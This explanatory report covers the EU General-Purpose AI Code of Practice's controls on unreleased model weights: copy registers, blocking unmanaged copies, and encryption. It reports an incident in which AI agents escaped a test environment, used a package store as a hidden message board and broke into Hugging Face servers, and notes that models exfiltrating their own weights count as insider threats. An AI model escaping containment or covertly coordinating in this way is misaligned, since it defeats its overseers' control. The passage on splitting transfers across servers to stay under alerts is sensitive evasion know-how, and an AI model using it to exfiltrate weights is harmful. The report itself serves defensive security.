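# Technical controls for unreleased model weights in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

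## Which model weights the Code covers and how its ten controls are framed

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates artificial intelligence. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models. Ten points near the end of that chapter concern only the weights, or learned numbers, of models that the public cannot download. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who drafted the chapter, call weights "model parameters" in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

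### What a thief gets

A language model turns text into numbers and runs a very long series of multiplications and additions on them. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over trillions of words, until the output is useful. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, describes weights as the part of a model that encodes its core capabilities. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they don't lose months of work in a crash. A checkpoint from late in training can be nearly as valuable as the finished model.

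Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a small model with one billion weights takes up 2 gigabytes and a very large one with a trillion takes up 2 terabytes. The larger file fits on a portable drive and would take about four and a half hours to send over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second. Rounding each weight to half a byte cuts the file to a quarter of the size, usually with some loss of quality. Checkpoints that developers keep to resume training are several times larger because they also hold the training program's working numbers, but a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need those numbers.

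That file contains almost everything the developer paid for, because the data, the research and the months of computing all went into setting its numbers. To use them, a thief needs hardware, software for running models, which is free, and the layout of the model, which the labels and dimensions in the file largely reveal. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, and a few servers can hold a trillion weights in memory. The developer cannot see what the thief asks the stolen model, refuse a request or close an account, and the thief can retrain the model until it stops refusing. RAND therefore describes the thief's power to abuse stolen weights as nearly unrestrained. A company's research methods are harder to steal all at once. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas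 weights form one digital object. This makes weights easy to steal but also, in principle, possible to secure.

### From the AI Act to Appendix 4

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, according to its *General FAQ*. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs say they drafted it for roughly 5 to 15 companies.

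The Code specifies what counts as adequate protection, which Article 55 leaves open. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough, while one that does (a signatory) can point to the Code. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The signatories listed there include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, checks whether signatories follow the Code, but following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now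 inspect AI models, block market access*.

In Commitment 6 of the chapter, signatories promise enough security to keep the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release at an acceptable level. Each must write its own Security Goal, stating which attackers its security has to withstand, and put in place measures that meet it. Appendix 4 lists 25 points that these measures have to address. Six, in Appendix 4.2, concern storing, moving and running unreleased weights, and four, in Appendix 4.3, concern the interfaces through which people and programs reach those weights. The remaining fifteen deal with general network security, insider threats, and testing and monitoring.

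### What counts as unreleased

The Code's glossary does not define "unreleased", but under Commitment 6 the protections last until the weights are "publicly available for download or securely deleted". Unreleased weights are therefore weights that the public cannot download, even if the company has launched the model. A commercial model that millions of people use through an app or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send it requests) is unreleased as long as its weights stay on the developer's own or rented servers. So is a half-trained checkpoint known only to the research team. The glossary also extends "model" to versions with few or no safety measures. Companies often keep a "helpful-only" version for testing that does not refuse requests, and its weights would be especially useful to a criminal.

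The duty ends when the weights are published or securely deleted, and it does not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. The comparison is made version by version, so a company could argue that an early checkpoint is exempt while the finished model is not. Commitment 6 includes no test for "inferior", although elsewhere in the chapter signatories have to compare benchmark scores when they want to treat a new model as no riskier than an older one. It is therefore unclear whether the exemption covers a model that is better than every downloadable rival at programming but worse at chemistry. The exemption also widens over time, because whenever somebody publishes a stronger open model, the duty ends for every closed model that is now weaker.

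### Models that never reach the market

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that a company builds for its own use and never sells. The question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Andrš argues that the Act may still cover such models and that companies cannot count on secrecy to keep them out of its scope.

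The Act's wording gives the opposing view considerable support. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the market. Article 3(63) excludes models from the definition while they are used for research, development or prototyping before that point, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the duties should not apply to a company's own model when it is used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), a law firm's guide, concludes that the Act generally does not cover models in internal use only. In 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, Zhang Ying reads the definitions similarly and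 regards the result as a structural gap in the law.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research that tests the arguments on both sides, makes the fullest case for coverage. One argument stretches "placing on the market" to include use in the provider's own business, but Pistillo concedes that this nearly erases the Act's distinction between marketing a product and putting it into service. A better argument rests on another sentence of Recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Because weights are of little use alone, companies that use a model internally nearly always build it into a system with tools and permissions, and on this reading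 the Act would apply from that point. Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be odd, because the Act would cover weaker, specialised systems inside a company but not the most capable models there.

The European Commission's interpretation falls between the two camps. Its guidelines define placing on the market to include use in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative answer. Much will depend on how "essential" is interpreted. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial products seems essential to them, but it is less clear whether the term covers a model that researchers use to try out ideas for a distant successor. Location may also matter, since a laboratory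 that runs an internal system only in California can deny that it has put anything into service in the Union.

The Code does not settle the dispute, because its glossary defers to the Act's definitions. It does cover models being developed for the market. Signatories promise protection "along the entire model lifecycle", including the period before launch, and Pistillo treats that duty as separate from the dispute. The doubt therefore concerns models that are never released. Pistillo's argument from Recital 97 is persuasive for a model that staff in Europe use every day as an assistant. It is much weaker for a model that exists only to be tested, which seems to be the case Article 2(8) was written for, and the OpenAI model may have been close to that. The same uncertainty affects incident reporting. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude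 that the Act did require a report of the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, but that it may not require one for later incidents.

### The ten controls

Each point in Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 begins with a mitigation objective, which is the result the signatory must achieve, followed by a control, marked (a), for achieving it. The table gives both in plain words. An interface here is any program or command through which a person or another program accesses the weights while they are in use, and a hardened interface is built to stop its user from copying them out.

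| Point | Objective | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (1) | Account for every stored copy of the weights | A secure internal register of all devices and locations that hold weights |
| 4.2 (2) | Prevent unauthorised copying to devices that the company does not manage | Access management on every device that stores weights, with an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
| 4.2 (3) | Prevent unauthorised access while weights are in transit or in storage | Encryption, as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security and with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip |
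| 4.2 (4) | Prevent unauthorised access during temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep its contents |
| 4.2 (5) | Prevent unauthorised access during use | Confidential computing, as appropriate: processors that seal data off from the rest of the machine while working on it and give signed proof of their state |
| 4.2 (6) | Prevent unauthorised physical access to the machines | Entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces only for staff who need it, with regular inspections for intruders and stray devices |
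| 4.3 (1) | Prevent unnecessary access through interfaces | Explicit permission for only the people and programs that need it, multi-factor authentication, and a check at least every six months |
| 4.3 (2) | Reduce the risk of exploitable flaws and data leaks | Thorough review of every such interface by a security team, and/or automated review of its code to the highest standard in use for other sensitive code |
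| 4.3 (3) | Reduce the risk that someone extracts the weights | Hardened interfaces, by methods such as a cap on the rate of output |
| 4.3 (4) | Reduce the risk from insiders and hijacked accounts | A limit on how many people have access through an interface that is not hardened |

### Which words bind

Signatories must meet each objective, but they may replace the listed control with another measure that achieves the same objective. They must justify the change in the Model Report, the document on a model's risks and protections that goes to the AI Office. The wording of the objectives therefore matters. Six of the ten call for "prevention", three for "reduction of the risk", and the first for accountability. No security measure prevents all unauthorised access. Since Appendix 4 exists to meet the Security Goal, the sensible reading of "prevention" is prevention against the attackers named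 in that goal.

"Including" is stricter in the Code than in ordinary English. Samwald and colleagues define it in the glossary as introducing a list that is incomplete but sets the minimum. Signatories must take appropriate security measures "including" those in Appendix 4, so a company that has implemented all 25 points may still have to do more if its Security Goal requires it. The same word introduces the 256-bit encryption and the security chip, so both are part of the minimum for that control. In the point on hardened interfaces, "such as" only introduces an example, so a company can harden an interface without capping its output and still be using the listed control.

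"As appropriate" qualifies only two of the ten controls, encryption and confidential computing. The encryption control calls for weights to be "always encrypted" in transit and storage "as appropriate", and the two phrases are in tension. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so cost or inconvenience alone is a poor reason for leaving out confidential computing. The other eight controls have no such qualifier. A small signatory cannot decide that a register of copies is inappropriate for a company of its size, though it could try to show that something else keeps account of the copies equally well. Measure 6.2 also lets signatories phase in protections as their models become more capable.

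### The attackers in view

Every Security Goal must cover at least outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with substantial hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. It must also cover insiders, and the glossary counts AI models as insiders, so a model that copies out its own weights is an insider threat, just as an engineer who stole them would be. Hostile states are covered only as "other expected threat actors", so each signatory decides whether it expects them.

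Security engineers usually describe such ambitions in terms of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Nevo and colleagues proposed these in a 2024 report as sets of protections, each matched to a stronger class of attacker, from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states at SL5. The team identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes the top level as a defence that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The outside attacker that the Code sets as a minimum closely resembles the third of RAND's five classes, which puts the Code's minimum protection somewhere near SL3, though the Code itself prescribes no level. It mentions the RAND report only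 as an example of the guidance with which signatories should compare their protections when they write a Model Report.

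## Recording every copy of the weights and blocking unauthorised copying

A team of experienced attackers with months to spend needs only one copy of the weights, so it will look for the worst-guarded one. RAND (2024) notes that weights remain easy to steal from an otherwise well-protected company if less secure copies exist elsewhere. It treats gathering the copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other protections. Appendix 4.2 addresses this problem with the register of copies in point (1) and with access management and alerts in point (2). An unmanaged device, in point (2), is any computer that the company's security team does not configure, monitor and have the power to lock.

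Point (1) requires signatories to record every copy of the weights, but the final Code does not limit the number of copies.

### What counts as a copy

Point (1) covers "all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". Anything on a disk, tape or portable drive therefore belongs in the register, including every training checkpoint. Weights that exist only in a server's working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, do not count as stored, and other points of the Appendix cover them.

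Compressed versions, in which engineers have rounded the weights to fewer bits, also belong in the record. Fine-tuned versions, which developers make by training a finished model a little further for a special purpose, are either complete new sets of weights or adapters, which are small files of changes that work only with the original model. An adapter that removes a model's refusals would be valuable to a thief who already has the original, so it is sensible to list adapters too.

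The copies that software makes automatically are easier to overlook. Backup systems copy whole disks every night. Servers that answer users' requests often cache the weights on a local disk so that they can restart quickly. When a program running a language model crashes, the operating system may save the contents of its memory to disk so that engineers can look for the fault. That file can contain the weights, and people are likely to forget to delete it because nobody asked for it.

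Engineers also split large models across machines, so a single disk may hold only a fragment. RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities, because many models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the weights to process any given word. Fragments therefore need entries too. If a storage system keeps each file on several drives in case one fails, one entry per file is enough for counting, provided the company can find out which drives hold the file when it discards one.

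### A fleet with 2,120 copies

Suppose a model has one trillion weights of one byte each, so a copy takes up 1 terabyte. Its developer has 40 checkpoints, the last of which is the finished model, and keeps all 40 in each of three regions so that a fire in one data centre cannot destroy them, which makes 120 copies. The finished model runs on 2,000 servers, each of which caches a full copy on its own disk. The developer therefore has 2,120 stored copies, 94% of which are caches.

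If the servers instead load the weights over the network straight into memory, 120 stored copies remain, but restarts take longer. A server with a 100-gigabit connection needs 80 seconds to fetch a terabyte, which is tolerable. After a power cut, however, all 2,000 servers need the file at once, and a central store sending out one terabyte a second would take 33 minutes to supply them, unless the servers pass pieces to each other. An intruder can still try to reach the weights in memory on the 2,000 machines, but a thief can no longer steal the model by taking a disk from one of these servers. Keeping the finished model in three regions and the other 39 checkpoints in only one would reduce the number of stored copies to 42.

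Each additional copy adds to the risk of theft. If each copy had the same small chance *p* of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one of *n* copies would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an illustrative *p* of 1 in 10,000, that is about 1.2% for 120 copies and 19% for 2,120. Real copies are not independent, however. Two thousand identical servers have the same flaws, and an intruder who can break into one can probably break into the rest, so the caches are closer to one large risk than to 2,000 small ones. A single forgotten copy on a researcher's laptop may be a bigger danger than all the caches combined.

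### Where RAND would allow copies

RAND's security levels restrict where weights may be kept and how people may copy them. Each level includes the rules of the levels below it.

| Level | Where weights may be stored | Making copies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly in the data centres of standard cloud companies | No specific rule |
| SL2 | Only on servers, never on laptops or other local devices | Untracked copies allowed on the internal network if they meet the level's other rules; the company either blocks copies that break the rules or searches for them regularly |
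| SL3 | A small number of centrally managed locations, on machines not shared with other organisations or less secure programs | Several people, including a key executive, approve each full copy; the company monitors and records the copying |
| SL4 | Protected sites, from a single server to a whole data centre, physically separate from the outside world apart from a few controlled connections | As SL3 |
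| SL5 | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use | As SL3 |

The Code is stricter than SL2 in one respect, because it requires a record of every copy, whereas RAND lets researchers at that level make untracked copies. It is looser than SL3, because neither point requires anyone to approve new copies or limits where copies may be kept. A company could list hundreds of copies on its employees' managed laptops and still have the register that point (1) describes, although it would struggle to show that this met its Security Goal. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though probably less and less in future. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends secure servers over local devices.

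Under RAND's approval rule, one approval can cover a number of copies fixed in advance, which makes the rule workable for a fleet with 2,000 caches. An executive could authorise up to 2,000 caches in named data centres, and software would block any beyond that limit. SL3 also limits the power to make copies to 20 people. Every signatory must plan for attackers close to those SL3 covers, so SL3's rules on copying are a reasonable model for a company that wants to do more than keep a list of its copies.

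### What to write in the register

Point (1) requires a record of only devices and locations. A company needs to record more than that if it wants to search for copies, compare the results with its list and prove that copies were deleted. The table shows a workable set of fields, with an invented entry.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Copy number | 0417 | Identifies this copy in approvals and logs |
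| Model and version | Model A, checkpoint 31, does not refuse requests | Shows how much harm a theft could do |
| Form | Complete, 8 bits per weight, 1 terabyte | Tells searchers what to look for |
| Fingerprint | A 64-character code computed from the file | Reveals changes and identifies the file elsewhere |
| Device | Serial numbers of the server and its drives | Makes a missing drive traceable |
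| Location and operator | Data centre in Dublin, rented from a cloud company | Shows whom to call after a break-in |
| Owner | A named engineer | Gives one person the job of answering for it |
| Reason and approval | Regional backup, approved 3 March by two named managers | Separates permitted copies from the rest |
| Encryption key | The key's reference number, never the key itself | Lets the company destroy the right key later |
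| Expiry date | 1 September | Forces someone to renew the copy or delete it |
| Deletion | Date, method and witness | Closes the entry without erasing it |

It is better to have a program make every copy of the weights than to have engineers record copies by hand in a spreadsheet, which will soon be out of date. When an engineer requests a copy, the program checks the approval, records the copy and only then copies the file, so the engineer never handles it. Storage servers can refuse weights that arrive in any other way. This approach fits RAND's advice at SL3 to enforce security rules in code wherever possible. It also makes searches for unlisted copies more useful, since any copy found must have bypassed the program.

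The register also needs protection, because an intruder could use it to find every copy and identify which versions lack safety training. Few people should be able to read all of it, and nobody should be able to alter old entries. RAND's recommendations for SL2 already include this kind of log, which accepts new records but not edits, for every sensitive interaction with the weights.

### Finding the copies that nobody listed

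Even a good register starts out incomplete, because the company will have made copies before setting it up. Unrecorded copies are easier to find because files of hundreds of gigabytes are fairly rare. A scanning program can list every large file on every known server and storage account, then read the first part of each, where common file formats for weights record the names and dimensions of the model's layers. The program will miss files that someone has encrypted or cut into small pieces, as well as any in storage accounts that the security team doesn't know about. The cloud company's bills can help the team find those accounts.

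Searches for copies of the weights also need to cover tools not normally used to store them. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they used Artifactory, a program for storing software packages, as an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They later used a previously unknown flaw in the same program to reach the internet. The agents stored messages in Artifactory, not weights, but a package store can also hold large files.

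The search should extend to outside services. For its *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, the security company Wiz scanned GitHub, a code-sharing site, for passwords and access tokens belonging to 50 leading AI companies. It found verified leaks at 65% of the companies it could analyse. One unnamed company had left a Hugging Face access token in a deleted copy of some code, and the token gave access to about 1,000 of its private models. Wiz did not report that any models were stolen, and they may have been anything from valuable products to abandoned experiments. But such a token works from any computer, so the company's control over its own devices would not have helped. If the company had kept a register of the hosting service and its access tokens, it would at least have known what was at risk.

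Staff then compare the scan with the register entry by entry, because the totals can match even when the entries don't. In the example fleet, the scan might find 2,120 copies, the same number as the register lists, even though three are unlisted copies in a researcher's folder and three listed copies disappeared with a drive that a technician removed. An unlisted copy usually has an innocent explanation, and its owner can have it approved or deleted. A missing copy is more serious, and the company should assume that an outsider has it until somebody finds the drive.

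### Copies in other companies' hands

In the best-documented leak through a partner, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unknown language model on Hugging Face in January 2024, and a link soon appeared on the forum 4chan. Testers found that it performed nearly as well as GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral AI, confirmed a few days later that the model was Mistral's, VentureBeat reported. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and called it an old model that Mistral had distributed quite openly. RAND cites press coverage of this leak and an earlier one at Meta, and counts at least one, and possibly two, permanent leaks of leading models.

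The leaked file was a compressed version, so a program looking for an exact match with the full-size original would have missed it. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights. If a company puts a different mark in each partner's copy and records it in the register, it can tell which partner a leaked file came from, though by then the file is public. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and Mistral does not seem to have tried very hard to get the file back.

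A signatory would currently find it difficult to put an unreleased model on a customer's machines. The register has to include those machines, and point (2) requires access management on every device that stores weights, whoever owns it. The signatory would have to enrol the machines in its own security system or persuade the AI Office that the customer's protections were as good. It is usually simpler to keep the weights and let the customer send requests to the model.

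Customers who can only send requests to a model can still misuse it. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a group had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. The group was using the model and had not copied its weights, so a register of copies would have shown nothing unusual. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. If each company had held a copy of the weights, many of those people could have leaked the weights themselves, which would have been far worse.

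Cloud companies are harder to avoid because many developers rent servers from them. A developer can enrol a rented server in its own security system, but it cannot inspect the cloud company's backups or watch the technicians who replace broken drives. The contract therefore needs to state where copies may be stored, whether the host makes its own backups and how quickly it must report a break-in. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. After a breach like that, every company with private models on the site has to find out at once which models it kept there.

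### Deleting copies and proving it

A signatory that wants to stop protecting an old model without publishing it has to show that every copy is gone. The ordinary delete command is not enough, because it usually removes only the file's entry from the disk's index and leaves the contents in place until something else overwrites them. Solid-state drives also move data around internally, so even overwriting a file can leave the old version behind. Earlier backups can also contain the file, so its entry in the register should stay open until they expire.

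If the company encrypted the copy, it can make it unreadable by destroying the key. This is especially useful in the example fleet, where staff would otherwise have to clean 2,000 disks to remove the caches. It also works on a cloud company's machines if the host never had the key, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the host's word that a file is gone. If the copy wasn't encrypted, staff have to use the drive's built-in erase function or shred the drive, and record its serial number, the date and a witness. RAND lists taking data from discarded drives that nobody has wiped or shredded among the easy, low-risk ways to steal it.

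### Keeping copies off unmanaged devices

To block copying, a company needs to tell its own computers from everyone else's. The security team enrols each computer by installing software that enforces settings, reports suspicious activity and can lock the machine remotely. It also gives the computer a certificate, a digital identity that is hard to copy. Storage servers check both the person and the machine before they send anything. If an engineer logs in from a home computer with the right password, the servers refuse the request because that computer has no certificate. RAND's SL3 applies the same principle to the whole network, so devices that don't comply with company policy cannot connect. At this level, RAND also suggests disabling USB ports for devices that the company has not approved.

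Storage permissions can limit who is able to copy the weights, since anyone who can read a file can usually copy it. Most people who work with a model need only to run or test it, which they can do through a program that reads the weights for them. Very few need to read the file itself. At SL2, RAND forbids copying the weights into an ordinary file on an arbitrary system, where these permissions would no longer apply. The Code's alert covers copying to unmanaged devices, so an employee who copies the weights to a managed laptop would not set it off, although the laptop would then belong in the register. A careful company will set the alert to cover every device that lacks approval to hold weights, managed or not.

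Monitoring software can recognise copied weights by their fingerprint, a short code computed from every byte of the file. It looks for files with the same code on laptops, in outgoing mail and in cloud folders. Changing a single byte changes the code completely. Fingerprinting each block of the file separately, which takes about 15,600 fingerprints for a terabyte in 64-megabyte blocks, also detects some copies that have been split up, but not copies whose weights were rounded or encrypted first.

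A theft of documents from Google shows how easily an insider can get around monitoring that follows files. Linwei Ding, an engineer convicted by a jury in January 2026, uploaded more than two thousand pages of Google's AI secrets to a personal cloud account over about a year, according to the US Department of Justice. Prosecutors said he had pasted text and diagrams into a notes app on a work laptop and exported them from there, Bloomberg Government reported in *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. This left the original files in place. Model weights are too large to paste into a notes app, but compressing them has much the same effect, because the thief takes the contents in a new file that the software doesn't recognise.

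The size of a transfer is harder to disguise. Suppose one server in the example fleet produces 10,000 tokens, or pieces of words, a second across all its users, at about 4 bytes each. It sends out roughly 3.5 gigabytes a day, so a terabyte is more than nine months of its normal traffic. An alert at 10 gigabytes a day would catch anyone who copied the file in one go. A thief could avoid the alert by taking 5 gigabytes a day on top of the normal traffic, which would take 100 days for a version compressed to 500 gigabytes. A thief who controlled 100 servers could take a different piece from each and finish in a single day without setting off the alert. The monitoring system therefore has to add up transfers across servers and over long periods. RAND recommends adding up activity in a similar way, across sessions and users, to spot suspicious requests to a model.

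Transfer volume is a poor signal of unauthorised copying from the central storage servers, because they normally send terabytes to other machines all day. Blocking transfers from these servers to all but a short list of approved machines protects the weights better than judging whether a transfer looks unusual.

Blocking is also the only measure that works fast enough. Point (2) aims to prevent unauthorised copying, which an alert alone cannot do. A terabyte takes more than two hours to leave over a one-gigabit office connection, which gives a night security team some chance of stopping it, but only 80 seconds over the 100-gigabit links common in data centres. Companies have taken far longer to notice a theft. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) describes a lawsuit in which xAI alleges that a researcher copied confidential files,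 not weights, to personal devices on 25 July 2025. The company found out on 11 August, during a routine review of its logs.

Appendix 4.5 of the Code (Samwald et al.) requires detection software on all networks and devices and a security team that monitors its alerts and responds in time. Recognising the alerts that matter is difficult. Axios reported that, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI admitted some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner. A developer can get a clearer signal by leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has reason to open, so that any access to it is suspicious. RAND includes such decoys in SL3 but adds that many experts think they don't work.

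## Encrypting weights in storage and in transit

Encryption can make a stolen copy of the weights worthless, because a thief without the key has only random-looking bytes. In point (3), Samwald and colleagues set the minimum at 256-bit security, with the keys stored on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The company then has to guard a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of weights, and most of the difficult decisions are about who holds the key.

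### How two machines come to share a key

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble data and to restore it. The standard cipher, AES, uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Engineers usually run it in a mode called GCM, which adds a short tag to each piece of data so that decryption fails if anyone has altered the weights. One GCM message can hold at most about 64 gigabytes, so the program has to split the file, for example into the same 15,600 pieces of 64 megabytes used for fingerprinting. Each piece encrypted with the same key needs a different number, because an eavesdropper could combine two pieces that share a number and cancel out the scrambling.

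A symmetric cipher requires both machines to have the same key, which they can agree on over an open line through a key exchange. In the elliptic-curve version, a point *G* on a curve is public. One machine picks a secret number *a* and sends *aG*, and the other picks *b* and sends *bG*. Both can then compute *abG* and derive the key from it. An eavesdropper sees *aG* and *bG* but would have to work backwards to *a* or *b*, which is extremely hard. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, performs such an exchange for each new connection and then encrypts the traffic with a symmetric cipher. The machines also check each other's digital signatures, since otherwise an impostor between them could carry out a separate exchange with each.

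### The data key and the wrapping key

A TPM is much too slow to decrypt a terabyte of weights, so companies use two layers of keys. The server's processor encrypts the weights with a data key, and a TPM or another secure device encrypts the data key with a wrapping key that never leaves the device. The wrapped data key can be stored with the encrypted weights because nobody can use it without the wrapping key.

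This makes the wrapping key easy to replace. If each of the 120 centrally stored copies in the example fleet has its own data key, changing the wrapping key means re-encrypting less than 4 kilobytes of data keys instead of 120 terabytes of weights. If a data key leaks, the company has to re-encrypt the weights, which doesn't protect a copy the thief already has. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, lists availability as well as secrecy among the protections that wrapping keys need. If a company loses its only wrapping key, it can no longer decrypt any of the weights stored under it.

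The table shows the path of the finished model from the central store to one of the 2,000 servers. The key service is a central system that creates keys, stores the wrapping keys and controls which machines may use them.

| Step | What happens | Who holds which key |
|---|---|---|
| Making the copy | The copying program gets a new data key from the key service and encrypts the weights | The key service holds the wrapping key; the program holds the data key until it finishes, then erases it |
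| Storage | The store keeps the encrypted file and the wrapped data key | The store has no key that opens either |
| Request | The server proves its identity to the store and the key service | The server's TPM holds the private key behind its certificate |
| Transit | The store sends the encrypted file over a TLS connection | Store and server share a session key and discard it afterwards |
| Unwrapping | The key service unwraps the data key and sends it to the server over another TLS connection | Key service and server both hold the data key briefly |
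| Loading | The server decrypts the weights into its working memory | The server holds the data key, then erases it |
| Caching, if any | The server keeps the encrypted file on its disk | The TPM holds a wrapping key of its own and wraps the data key with it |

Two layers of encryption protect the weights in transit, one under the data key and one under the session key. An eavesdropper who breaks the session encryption on the connection from the store gets only a file that is still encrypted under the data key. The connection to the key service is more sensitive because it carries the 32-byte data key.

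Many storage services instead encrypt everything on their disks by default, hold the keys themselves and decrypt a file for any account with permission to read it. This protects the weights if someone steals a drive, but not if they steal the password to one of those accounts. Only the session key protects the weights on the way to the server.

### What encryption costs in time

Encryption adds little delay. Modern processors have built-in AES instructions, and it is reasonable to assume that one core can encrypt 2 gigabytes a second. At that rate, one core would encrypt a terabyte in 8 minutes and 20 seconds, and 16 cores would take 31 seconds. Processors can also encrypt the file during the transfer, so the connection usually limits the speed.

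| Connection | Time to send 1 terabyte | Cores needed to encrypt at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1 |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes 20 seconds | 1 |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 7 |
| 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds | 25 |

A server that removes both layers of encryption as the file arrives needs about twice as many cores. At 400 gigabits per second, the load is noticeable but lasts less than half a minute.

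### Which algorithms reach 256 bits

An algorithm has *s* bits of security if breaking it takes about 2^*s* operations, according to NIST's 2024 draft on replacing older algorithms. An attacker has to try up to 2^256 keys to break AES-256, so it meets the security level the Code sets for stored weights.

Key exchange is weaker for the same key length. The best published attack on an elliptic curve takes a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of the number of points on the curve, so a 256-bit curve gives only about 128 bits of security. X25519, the most common key exchange on the internet, uses a curve of about that size. The table combines NIST's equivalences, as reproduced in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, with the ratings of ML-KEM in Project Eleven's *Appendix D*. ML-KEM is NIST's standard for post-quantum key exchange, which runs on ordinary computers and should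 also resist attacks by quantum computers.

| Bits of security | Symmetric cipher | RSA key, in bits | Elliptic-curve key, in bits | Post-quantum exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | Triple DES (obsolete) | 2,048 | 224 | None |
| 128 | AES-128 | 3,072 | 256 (X25519, P-256) | ML-KEM-512 |
| 192 | AES-192 | 7,680 | 384 (P-384) | ML-KEM-768 |
| 256 | AES-256 | 15,360 | 512 (P-521 exceeds this) | ML-KEM-1024 |

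P-521 and ML-KEM-1024 are the practical choices in the bottom row, since hardly anyone uses RSA keys of 15,360 bits. NIST rates post-quantum algorithms in five broad categories because nobody can predict the speed or cost of future quantum computers. ML-KEM-1024 qualifies for the row only because it is in the top category, which requires it to be at least as hard to break as AES-256. P-521 has 256-bit security against ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer could break it, along with RSA and every other elliptic curve in the table. AES is much less exposed, though the best known quantum attack would reduce the work of breaking AES-256 to about 2^128 steps.

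Appendix 4 does not specify whether the 256 bits apply to the cipher alone or to everything that protects its key. The second reading makes more sense, because an attacker who breaks the key exchange gets the AES key without having to attack AES. AES-256 over an X25519 connection therefore has only 128 bits of security, and could comply only under the first reading, which does not count a key exchange as "encryption". The difference matters little against the attackers every signatory must plan for, since a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to get through 2^128 of them. The extra bits are a safety margin in case someone finds a better method.

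In transit, the extra security margin takes very little work or bandwidth. Engineers have to restrict the servers' TLS settings to AES-256 and ML-KEM-1024, because servers otherwise often negotiate AES-128 and X25519. The larger key exchange adds about 3 kilobytes to a one-terabyte transfer.

### The default settings of a TPM

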